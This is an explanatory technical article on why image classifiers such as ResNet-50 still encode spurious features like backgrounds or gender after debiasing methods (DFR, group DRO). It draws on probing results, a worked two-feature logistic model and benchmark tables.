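# Spurious features that remain in a network's representations after debiasing

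## What does it mean for a network to encode a feature it does not use?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, as a core feature does. When a classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, the bird is the core feature and the lake or forest behind it is a spurious feature, because most photographs of ducks show water. A classifier trained on such photographs can score well by relying on the water, but it then misclassifies a duck in a forest.

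Networks also rely on spurious features in settings where more is at stake. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens. Researchers now have several methods that take fairly little compute to stop a classifier from relying on such a cue. The network may still encode the cue in its internal representations, even when its predictions no longer depend on it.

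A neural network classifier can be divided into two parts, a feature extractor and a head. The feature extractor, usually many layers deep, turns an input into a list of numbers called the feature vector (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, the image network used in many of the experiments). The head, which is the final linear layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a prediction. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or underconfident predictions.

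Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on some kinds of examples, so researchers split the data into groups. Each group contains the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. For instance, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across all the groups. It is still the standard measure, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) uses it with groups defined in the same way.

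### Two datasets

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up the two image tasks that most later work repeats. They made the first, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind appeared on the matching background.

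The second task uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether a person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender, as labeled in the collection. The correlation comes from who appears in the photographs, and nobody constructed it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the training counts for both tasks.

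| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

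The background in Waterbirds predicts both labels well, while gender in CelebA predicts only "not blond" well. The background alone gives the right label for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but only about a quarter of the women are blond, so gender cannot replace hair colour as a rule for the whole task. It can still tip a classifier towards "not blond" whenever the face is a man's, and with only 1,387 blond men among nearly 163,000 images, the resulting errors add little to the training loss.

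ERM shows the damage on both. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, in every group. On test images the Waterbirds network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, and the CelebA network 94.8% and 41.1%. (The Waterbirds average weights the groups as the training set does, because the test set itself is far more even.)

Worst-group accuracy is noisier than it looks because it is measured on the smallest groups. The CelebA validation set, for example, has 182 blond men. If accuracy on that group is near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is almost four percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

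### Changing the data and leaving the features alone

Data-level debiasing changes which examples a model trains on, or how much each one counts, without penalising the model's features or explanations of its outputs. Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. Reweighting keeps every example but gives rare ones more weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the whole network to minimise the loss of its worst group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes a feature extractor trained by ERM and fits a new head on group-balanced data. All four methods need labels for the spurious feature on at least part of the data.

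None of these objectives contains a term that rewards the extractor for discarding the background. DFR cannot discard it because it leaves the extractor unchanged. The other three may change the extractor, but only as a side effect of getting labels right in every group. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) concludes that when a method works by weighting examples, the extractor can still encode the spurious attribute even as the classifier on top becomes more robust.

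### Encoded and used

A network encodes a feature if a probe can recover it from the network's feature vector. A probe is a small model trained on frozen features to predict a chosen property. Encoding comes in degrees, and the natural measure is how far the probe's accuracy exceeds chance. On Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the background from the features of an ERM network that had been trained to classify the bird. The probe was about 91% accurate even in its worst group, well above chance.

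A network uses a feature if changing that feature, with all else fixed, changes the network's output, which includes the predicted probability as well as the resulting label. Waterbirds suits this test because researchers can remove the background from its images. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ERM network on the same test birds against plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The birds had not changed, so the backgrounds had caused the lost accuracy. The definition is just as clear for CelebA, but the test is much harder because nobody can change the gender of a face and leave everything else in the picture the same.

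The distinction between encoding a feature and using it predates debiasing researchers' interest in it and applies well beyond images. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates information that a system merely represents from information that its later computations use, and recommends removing or altering the information to tell which kind it is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit form of that test to amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and then measures the change in behaviour.

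A network can retain information from pretraining that its later task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was constant, so it could not help with the task. A probe nevertheless recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same quantity of mixed-tense data and 50% for guessing. When they trained the same type of network on the full data with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, probe accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%. Most of the tense information had therefore come from pretraining, and training on the task had not removed it.

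Image classifiers on these benchmarks also usually start from pretrained weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds did not consistently raise or lower how well the background could be predicted from the features, which fits this explanation. CelebA is a partial exception, because gender became less predictable during training for many of their models, even though they were not explicitly trained to remove it.

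A network can also use a feature that a particular probe fails to find at a particular place in the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. A probe reads the count accurately from some final-layer components, although swapping them no longer affects the answer. Some middle-layer components flip the answer when swapped, although a probe finds little there. The head can only respond to a feature that leaves some trace in the feature vector, but a given probe can miss that trace.

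Residual use means that a network still uses a feature after debiasing, but less than before. A dormant feature is encoded but not used, though later training could lead the network to use it.

### A model with two features

A model small enough to solve by hand makes these terms exact. The label y, the core feature c and the spurious feature s each take the value −1 or +1, and the two values of y are equally common. The core feature equals y 90% of the time, the spurious feature equals y 95% of the time, and the two features are independent given y. The extractor outputs the pair (c, s) unchanged. The head is a logistic classifier with weight a on c and weight b on s. It computes z = a·c + b·s and assigns y = +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

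The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Because c and s are independent given y, their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds:

ln [P(y = +1 | c, s) / P(y = −1 | c, s)] = ln [P(c | y = +1) / P(c | y = −1)] + ln [P(s | y = +1) / P(s | y = −1)]

The first term on the right is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 if c = +1 and −ln 9 if c = −1, so it equals c·ln 9. By the same argument, the second term equals s·ln(0.95/0.05) = s·ln 19. The head's z has this form, and the logistic loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, so a = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and b = ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

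Since 2.94 exceeds 2.20, z always has the same sign as s, so the model follows the spurious feature on every input, including the 14% where c and s disagree. It is correct exactly when s = y, so its accuracy is 95% on average and 0% in the two minority groups, where s ≠ y. For data drawn like the training data, no rule based on c and s does better than 95%, and a rule that ignored s would score 90%.

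If we balance the groups, s equals y half the time, so the evidence from s and its weight both become ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The weight on c stays at 2.20, because balancing the groups does not change the link between c and y. Accuracy is now 90% in every group. The extractor still outputs (c, s), and a probe that reads the second number recovers s without error. The model therefore encodes s perfectly but does not use it. The feature is also dormant, because a head refitted to the original data would again give s a weight of 2.94.

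Partial balancing leaves a nonzero weight on s. If s = y in 80% of the rebalanced data, for example, the weight is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

| Share of data with s = y | Weight on c | Weight on s | Accuracy where s = y | Accuracy where s ≠ y | P(y = +1) at c = +1, s = +1 | P(y = +1) at c = +1, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 32.1% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 | 90% | 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% |
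| 50% | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The bottom two rows have the same accuracy. Any weight on s between 0 and 2.20 gives this result, because c then always decides the sign. Yet in the middle row, flipping s moves the model's confidence from 97% to 69%. This residual use of s does not show up in worst-group accuracy. It would become visible if the core feature were fainter, as in blurred photographs, or if someone acted on the probabilities and not only on the labels.

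The additive form of this small model has some support. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the two features pass through the network nearly independently and are combined in the head. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied a similar but larger model in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, with a hundred noisy core coordinates and a hundred noisy spurious ones. Unlike c and s, which are all-or-nothing, real features are graded. This is one reason why ERM networks get 40% to 60% of their worst group right rather than 0%.

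The small model leaves out memorisation. With its two binary inputs and unlimited data, subsampling and reweighting lead to the same head. In large networks the two methods give different results, because a network that can memorise its few minority examples can reach a low reweighted loss while still relying on the spurious feature. In the 2020 experiments on CelebA, the narrowest network trained with reweighting had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while reweighted networks wide enough to fit the training set perfectly had errors above 60%. Subsampling did much better at that size. The small model can therefore be used to work out what a head does with given features, but not to predict which features a large network will learn.

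### Three questions for an auditor

Someone who has to approve a debiased classifier may want to know whether it uses the spurious feature now, whether it encodes the feature, or whether it could use the feature later. For the small model with its balanced head, we can read the answers from the weights, and they are no, yes and yes. In a real network, each question needs its own measurement. Deng and colleagues took three measurements on a single CelebA network trained with group DRO. The network's own head reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. A probe recovered gender from the network's features 92.5% of the time. A fresh head, fitted to the original biased data on the same frozen features, had a worst-group accuracy of only 40.7%, compared with 40.0% for a fresh head on ERM features.

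The probe result settles the second question for that network, and the fresh head's result means the answer to the third is yes, at least for anyone who retrains the head on biased data. The first question remains open because, as Deng and colleagues point out, neither result shows that the original head uses gender, and an accuracy of 86.3% is compatible with residual use.

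## Does retraining the last layer stop a classifier using the spurious feature?

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, so a probe will recover the Waterbirds background from the features equally well before and after. The question is how much the new last layer still relies on that background.

### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues take a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and train all of it by ERM on the biased data. This stage needs no group labels. They then discard the head, freeze the extractor and run held-out images through it to get one feature vector per image. They rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, so that a penalty on the weights applies equally to all features.

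The held-out images come from the validation set, and here the group labels are necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500 images for 2,048 features. With so many more features than images, a logistic regression can usually fit the images perfectly in countless ways, so they add a penalty on the size of the weights. If image i has feature vector h_i and label y_i (−1 or +1), the new head's weights w and offset b minimise

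Σ_i ln(1 + e^(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + λ·Σ_j |w_j|

The first sum is the logistic loss, and the second is an L1 penalty of strength λ. The penalty adds λ to the objective for each unit of a weight's absolute value, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays at zero unless moving it slightly away from zero reduces the loss by more than λ per unit, and many weights end up at exactly zero.

To choose λ, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the head on half of the validation data and keep the value that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the head ten times on the full validation set, drawing a new random sample from the larger groups each time, and average the weights. Averaging helps most on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy is 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with an average of three.

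### How much use remains

DFR can only work if the extractor has learned the core feature, and the test on birds against plain grey showed that the Waterbirds network had. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained without any minority images, so that the background perfectly predicted the label. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% on full images to 94.0% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the same grey images. All three networks could tell the birds apart about equally well once the background was removed. A full image's score is roughly the bird's score plus the background's, so retraining the last layer can reduce the background's contribution without much harm to the bird's.

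In the 2022 results, the new head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about level with group DRO. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, reran DFR and got 92.8% and 86.0%. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* lists exactly the 2022 values for DFR, so its comparison is not a further replication. Its own method, which uses no group labels, rescales the features from a frozen extractor and then retrains the head. It reaches 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. On chest X-rays, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%.

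Because worst-group accuracy can miss residual use, Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the backgrounds directly in ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes with known object outlines. They placed each object on seven new backgrounds. A head trained on ordinary photographs changed its prediction in 12.5% of cases, and a DFR head trained on objects with random backgrounds did so in 7.6%. In a second test, on images that combined objects and backgrounds at random, the share of answers that named the background's class instead of the object's fell from 14.8% with the first head to 11.2% with the DFR head. Some of those answers are probably ordinary mistakes that matched the background's class by chance, but together the two tests indicate that the DFR head still used the background, though less than the first head did.

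The same limit is more obvious with texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. This rose to 34.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to images with the original texture removed. In earlier work, training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found a similar result using images that combine a photographed object, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that correlates with the label. It scored how far each network's output depends on the object, with higher values meaning less dependence on the digit. The ERM network scored 69.9% and the DFR network 81.6%. The paper attributes the remaining dependence to ERM having already mixed the two features in the representation, so that a new last layer could only partly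 separate them.

### Waterbirds and skin lesions, group by group

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, checked whether a medical classifier still used a spurious feature after DFR. They repeated DFR on Waterbirds, then applied it to photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which the classifier has to label as malignant or benign. The spurious feature is a coloured patch attached to the patient's skin, which appears in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones.

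No malignant photograph had a patch, so Le and colleagues added patch segments to 60 malignant images for the held-out set and 479 for the test set. The held-out set has 240 images, 60 in each group.

| Group | ERM accuracy | DFR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
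| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 85.8% on skin lesions. These figures are the accuracy on the group that was worst under ERM. After DFR, a different group is the worst, with 91.3% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on skin lesions. Worst-group accuracy usually means the lowest accuracy over all groups, and by that definition the gain on skin lesions is 13 points instead of 21.

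The Waterbirds rows suggest that the classifier still uses the background after retraining. A last layer that treats water as evidence for "waterbird" will do better on waterbirds over water and worse on landbirds over water. Under ERM, accuracy was higher on the matching background by 13 points for landbirds and 24 for waterbirds. After DFR, the gaps were 4 points for landbirds and 2.5 for waterbirds. The remaining landbird gap is several times its sampling error, with about 2,000 test images on each background, but the waterbird gap is only about twice its sampling error. If one background merely made birds harder to see, both classes would probably do worse on it, instead of each doing better on its matching background.

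The skin lesion rows are harder to interpret. A patch could not mislead the network on the group that gained most attention, malignant lesions without a patch, which are also the only malignant images in the training set. A simpler explanation for this group's 64.4% is that benign training images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one, and by about four to one even among images without patches. Balanced held-out data also corrects this imbalance. Among test images without patches, DFR raised accuracy on malignant lesions by 21 points and lowered it on benign ones by 17, as would be expected if the retrained head predicts "malignant" more often. Much of the gain may therefore come from balancing the classes and have little to do with patches.

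With the new head, accuracy is higher on images with a patch in both classes, by 18 points for benign and 13 for malignant. This is puzzling, because if the head still used a patch as evidence of a benign lesion, patches would raise accuracy on benign images and lower it on malignant ones. Even the ERM network showed no drop on malignant images with added patches (65.0%, against 64.4% without), although only benign images had patches in its training data.

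One possible explanation is that the added patches look different from the real ones. In the held-out set, Le and colleagues added every patch that appears on a malignant image, while every patch on a benign image was in the original photograph. A head that can distinguish added patches from real ones has an almost perfect new cue for both classes, and would produce this pattern. Adding patches to benign images too would test this, but Le and colleagues did not do so. The groups also consist of different photographs, so benign images with patches may simply be easier to classify. The accuracies alone cannot establish whether the new head uses patches in the old way.

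### The zero weights

Le and colleagues also found that, on average over five runs, 65% of the weights in the retrained last layer were zero on Waterbirds and 96% were zero on skin lesions. They concluded that DFR had identified many irrelevant features and removed their effect.

The L1 penalty is a simpler explanation for the zero weights. Le and colleagues took their settings from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose method includes that penalty. The penalty produces many zeros whatever the features respond to, while logistic regression without it would leave almost no weights at exactly zero.

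Suppose the head gives nonzero weight to more than n features, where n is the number of images. Each feature is a list of n numbers, one per image, so some weighted combination of these features, with coefficients not all zero, equals zero on every image. Adding any multiple of those coefficients to the head's weights, positive or negative, changes no prediction on these images. At least one of the two directions doesn't raise the penalty, and moving far enough in that direction brings some weight to zero. Repeating this step leaves at most n nonzero weights, with the same predictions on these images and no higher penalty.

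With 240 images and 2,048 features, there is therefore a best head with at least 1,808 zero weights, or 88%. On Waterbirds, the validation counts from Le and colleagues allow about 186 images per group, or 744 in total, so the same argument gives 64% zeros for a single fit. (Averaging several fits can lower this share, because a weight stays at zero only if it is zero in every fit.) The reported 65% and 96% are not far above these minimums, so the number of zeros is weak evidence of how many features were spurious.

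A zero weight does not show that a feature was spurious. If several units respond to the lesion in much the same way, the L1 penalty may leave a nonzero weight on one and set the rest to zero. Debiasing also does not depend on zero weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%, still far above ERM's 74.9%. On CelebA it fell by about two points.

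### Units that respond to both features

The units that kept their weights provide more interesting evidence. In ResNet-50, each of the 2,048 features is the average of a coarse map of how strongly one unit responds at each place in the image. A class activation map adds up these maps, each multiplied by its feature's weight in the last layer, to show which parts of the image the class score comes from.

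Le and colleagues show such maps for three benign test images with patches. In one, DFR moved the high values from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion became more prominent, but part of the patch area stayed high. They also describe three kinds of individual units. The first kind, found among the units with zero weight, responds to patches, skin or image borders and hardly at all to the lesion. The other two kinds were among the units with large weights. One responds to the lesion whether or not a patch is present, and the other responds to the centre of the lesion when there is no patch but switches to the patch when there is one.

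Those mixed units could plausibly let a retrained head keep using the spurious feature, because the head cannot use only part of a unit's output. *Deep Attention Reweighting* reports something similar in its own images. Individual positions within a feature map often respond almost entirely to the object or almost entirely to the digit, but the network mixes the two when it condenses the map into the single number that reaches the head.

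Even so, a mixed unit with a large weight does not prove that the head uses the patch. If adding a patch to an image changes the j-th feature by Δ_j, the score changes by

Σ_j w_j·Δ_j

and the terms can cancel. Take one unit that outputs c + s and another that outputs s, where c is the core feature and s the spurious one. Weights of 1 and −1 give c alone, so the head ignores s although it uses two units that respond to it. The L1 penalty makes this more expensive, since the cancelling head has a total weight of 2 where a head that accepts the mixture has 1. A sparse head may therefore tolerate some residual use that a less sparse one would cancel. Le and colleagues measured neither the sum nor the number of mixed units.

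They accept that the activation maps may be inaccurate and that results on ISIC may not carry over to other data. They also leave open whether logistic regression failed to pick out the units that respond only to the lesion, or whether the extractor never learned the core feature well enough. Later work on why last-layer retraining succeeds helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### Balance in the held-out data

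Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set, which suggested that the two-stage procedure itself reduced bias somewhat. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no neural collapse on four image and text benchmarks, either during standard training or after more than three times as many steps. They had first suspected that this collapse, in which the feature vectors of all training images in a class converge towards their average, explained the effect. Majority images would have dominated that average and biased the ERM head, while held-out images, which the extractor had not seen, would not have collapsed.

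They then varied the group ratio (minority examples divided by majority examples) from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM training and for retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the plain ERM model on the held-out data. Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it hurt performance when the ratio was lower. A head retrained at a given ratio performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a set of online comments. Hill and colleagues used no explicit penalty on the weights, which is further evidence that the benefit does not come from sparsity.

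The two-feature model from the previous section behaves the same way. At group ratio r, the odds that the spurious feature agrees with the label are 1/r, so the head's weight on that feature is ln(1/r).

| Group ratio in the head's data | Weight on the spurious feature | Accuracy in the minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 90% |
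| 1 | 0 | 90% |

Accuracy recovers as soon as the spurious feature's weight drops below the core feature's 2.20, at a ratio of one to nine, but the classifier stops using the spurious feature only when the groups are fully balanced. Methods that balance groups approximately, for instance by upweighting images that the ERM network gets wrong, can therefore score well while the classifier still uses the spurious feature. Exact balance requires enough minority images to fit a head, and the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that very few may be available when data are scarce and the spurious correlation is strong.

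### Extractors that a new head cannot rescue

Retraining the last layer on perfectly balanced data does not help if the extractor has mixed the core and spurious features too thoroughly. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) analysed when this happens, focusing on two kinds of noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature does not determine, as when an expert mislabels an image. Spurious noise is how loosely the spurious feature correlates with the label.

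The simplest case has an extractor with a single output. Let c and s now be graded numbers, with the label y equal to c plus noise of variance η_c², and s equal to y plus noise of variance η_s². The combination that predicts y best in training is

u = α·c + (1 − α)·s, with α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

so the less noisy feature gets the larger share. Now break the correlation, so that s is pure noise, and refit the head. All it can do is rescale u. To restore c to full strength it multiplies by 1/α, which also multiplies the noise in s by (1 − α)/α = η_c²/η_s². The expected squared error becomes

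η_c² + (η_c²/η_s²)²·η_s² = η_c²·(1 + η_c²/η_s²)

A perfect predictor would have an error of η_c². Mixing adds only 11% to that error if the core noise has a third of the spurious noise's standard deviation, but makes it ten times as large if the core noise has three times the standard deviation, unless the head uses a weaker version of c. Ye and colleagues proved that the same factor, 1 + η_c²/η_s², is an upper limit after long training for two-layer linear networks with less core noise than spurious noise. For networks with more core noise than spurious noise, they proved a lower limit, which shows that the retrained head's error can be far above the best possible.

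Their experiments on real networks fit the theory. They flipped some of the Waterbirds labels to create core noise and kept the spurious noise at 5%. With no labels flipped, a new head on ERM-trained features beat a new head on the original pretrained features by 1.8 points in the worst group. With 10% flipped, it did 5.5 points worse, and it was already worse at 6%. Standard Waterbirds, which by their account has no core noise, is thus a favourable case for DFR. Skin lesions may well be a less favourable one, since a patch in the ISIC training data always predicts the label correctly and a diagnosis can be wrong.

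An extractor can also lose part of the core feature before the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) calls this core feature forgetting and retrains classifiers under controlled conditions to measure it separately from the encoding of the spurious feature. Hameed and colleagues tried to recover such losses by fitting the balanced head to selected features from all layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another skin lesion dataset, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and most of the selected features came from late layers, so these results are only modest evidence that earlier layers hold much that the last one lacks.

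Pretraining matters more when there is less training data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds extractor from random weights, DFR's worst-group accuracy was only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has more than thirty times as many training images, it was 85.0% without pretraining.

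## Does group-robust training remove the feature from the representation?

DFR cannot remove the background from the features, because it never changes the extractor. Group-robust methods train every layer, so they could remove a spurious feature. On CelebA, however, a probe recovered gender almost as accurately from a network trained with group DRO as from one trained with ERM.

### What the two objectives reward

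Group reweighting minimises the plain average of the group losses. With ℓ for the loss on one example, E_g for the average over group g and G for the number of groups, the objective is

(1/G)·Σ_g E_g[ℓ]

Izmailov and colleagues implement it by sampling every group equally often. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss instead:

max_g ( E_g[ℓ] + C/√n_g )

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The gradient of a maximum is the gradient of its largest term, so training works mainly on the group that is currently worst.

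The term C/√n_g adjusts for networks usually generalising worse from small groups. It is constant within a group, so it affects only which group counts as the worst. On Waterbirds, C = 3 adds 0.40 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two totals are equal only when the network's loss on the waterbirds on land is 0.35 lower than its loss on the landbirds on land.

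In the two-feature model from the first section, both objectives give the spurious feature s a weight of zero. Under group DRO, a positive weight lowers the loss where s agrees with the label and raises it where s disagrees, and a negative weight does the reverse, so any nonzero weight increases the largest group loss. The extractor in that model was fixed, but a real network can stop using s either because the head gives it no weight or because the extractor no longer outputs it.

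### Balanced heads on group-robust features

Izmailov and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s with several methods, using three runs per method. They recorded each network's worst-group accuracy, then replaced its head with a DFR head fitted to group-balanced validation data. Early stopping here means keeping the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Training method | Waterbirds, own head | Waterbirds, balanced head | CelebA, own head | CelebA, balanced head |
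|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group reweighting, last checkpoint | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Group reweighting, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO, last checkpoint | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

The networks range from 44% to 91% with their own heads and from 85% to 91% with balanced heads. Group DRO with early stopping beats ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA when both keep their own heads, but with balanced heads it is 1.2 points behind on Waterbirds and 1.7 ahead on CelebA. The best group DRO networks gain almost nothing from a balanced head, so their own heads were already close to the best available for those features.

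On Waterbirds, the accuracy of Group DRO's own head falls 22 points between the best checkpoint and the last one, but a balanced head on the last checkpoint still reaches 88.2%. Late in training, Group DRO's head goes back to relying on the background, while the extractor keeps most of its information about the bird.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO improves the weighting of features in the last layer and does not learn better core features. The claim about core features follows from the table, but the claim about weighting, while likely, needs more evidence. A balanced head gives the same result whether or not the extractor still encodes the background. In the two-feature model, a balanced head scores 90% in every group whether the extractor outputs (c, s) or only c. Group DRO could therefore have erased the background and produced the same row in the table.

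Fitting a new head to biased data can distinguish these cases, because the head uses the spurious feature if the representation still contains it. On CelebA, as described in the first section, such a head did about as badly on group DRO features as on ERM features, so most of group DRO's gain was in the head, at least for that network.

Waterbirds is also a weak test of whether a method improves the extractor. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced head to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after ordinary training on Waterbirds. For a larger network with more pretraining, training on Waterbirds raised the figure only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Pretraining supplies nearly everything the head needs, which leaves little room for one training method to outperform another. CelebA leaves more room, since every network they tested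 improved when trained on it.

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found a larger difference between the methods. Group DRO generally corrected networks more than DFR did, with a noticeable gain in average group accuracy on most of the study's datasets, though it took longer to converge. Group DRO could have improved the features. But it was also trained on the full training set, while DFR used a small subset with the same number of minority examples, so the extra majority examples may simply have produced a better head. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

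### Probing for the spurious feature

Izmailov and colleagues also trained probes to predict the spurious feature itself. They ran these probes during both ERM and group DRO training, but for group DRO they discuss only worst-group accuracy on the label. As the first section described, ERM training had no consistent effect on how predictable the feature was on Waterbirds, and it made gender less predictable in many CelebA networks. It made the spurious feature more predictable on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are associated with the label "contradiction". The probe's worst-group accuracy at detecting such words rose from 69.9% to 83.6% for the language model BERT-Base, and by smaller amounts for two DeBERTa models.

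Deng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with six methods, froze them, and fitted a linear probe for gender to each network's features on the validation images. They measured the probe's accuracy on test images, with three random seeds per method.

JTT ("just train twice") trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. LfF ("learning from failure") trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased network performs poorly. DebiAN alternates between training one network to find biases and training a classifier to avoid them.

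| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, own head | Gender probe accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 93.2% ± 0.1 |
| LfF | 58.7% | 90.6% ± 2.5 |
| DebiAN | 64.4% | 92.8% ± 1.1 |
| DFR | 80.6% | 91.9% ± 0.2 |
| JTT | 81.1% | 93.4% ± 0.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 92.5% ± 0.1 |

Worst-group accuracy varies by 42 points across these methods, but probe accuracy varies by less than three. The probe can detect a loss of gender information, since its accuracy fell to 72.2% when Deng and colleagues added a penalty to group DRO that pulls the network's features for men and women together.

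Group DRO is 0.7 points below ERM, which is more than the variation between seeds. But a gap of this size can come from differences in how Deng and colleagues trained the networks or chose the checkpoints, so it does not show that group DRO removed some of the gender information. DFR is 1.3 points below ERM even though it cannot remove anything from its extractor, which they trained separately instead of reusing the ERM network.

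Group DRO is also within one point of ERM on probes for each of eleven other attributes, such as lipstick and hair colour. Its largest drops are on gender and the two attributes most closely tied to it, lipstick and heavy makeup. This might suggest slight suppression, but DFR's features show drops at least as large on the same three.

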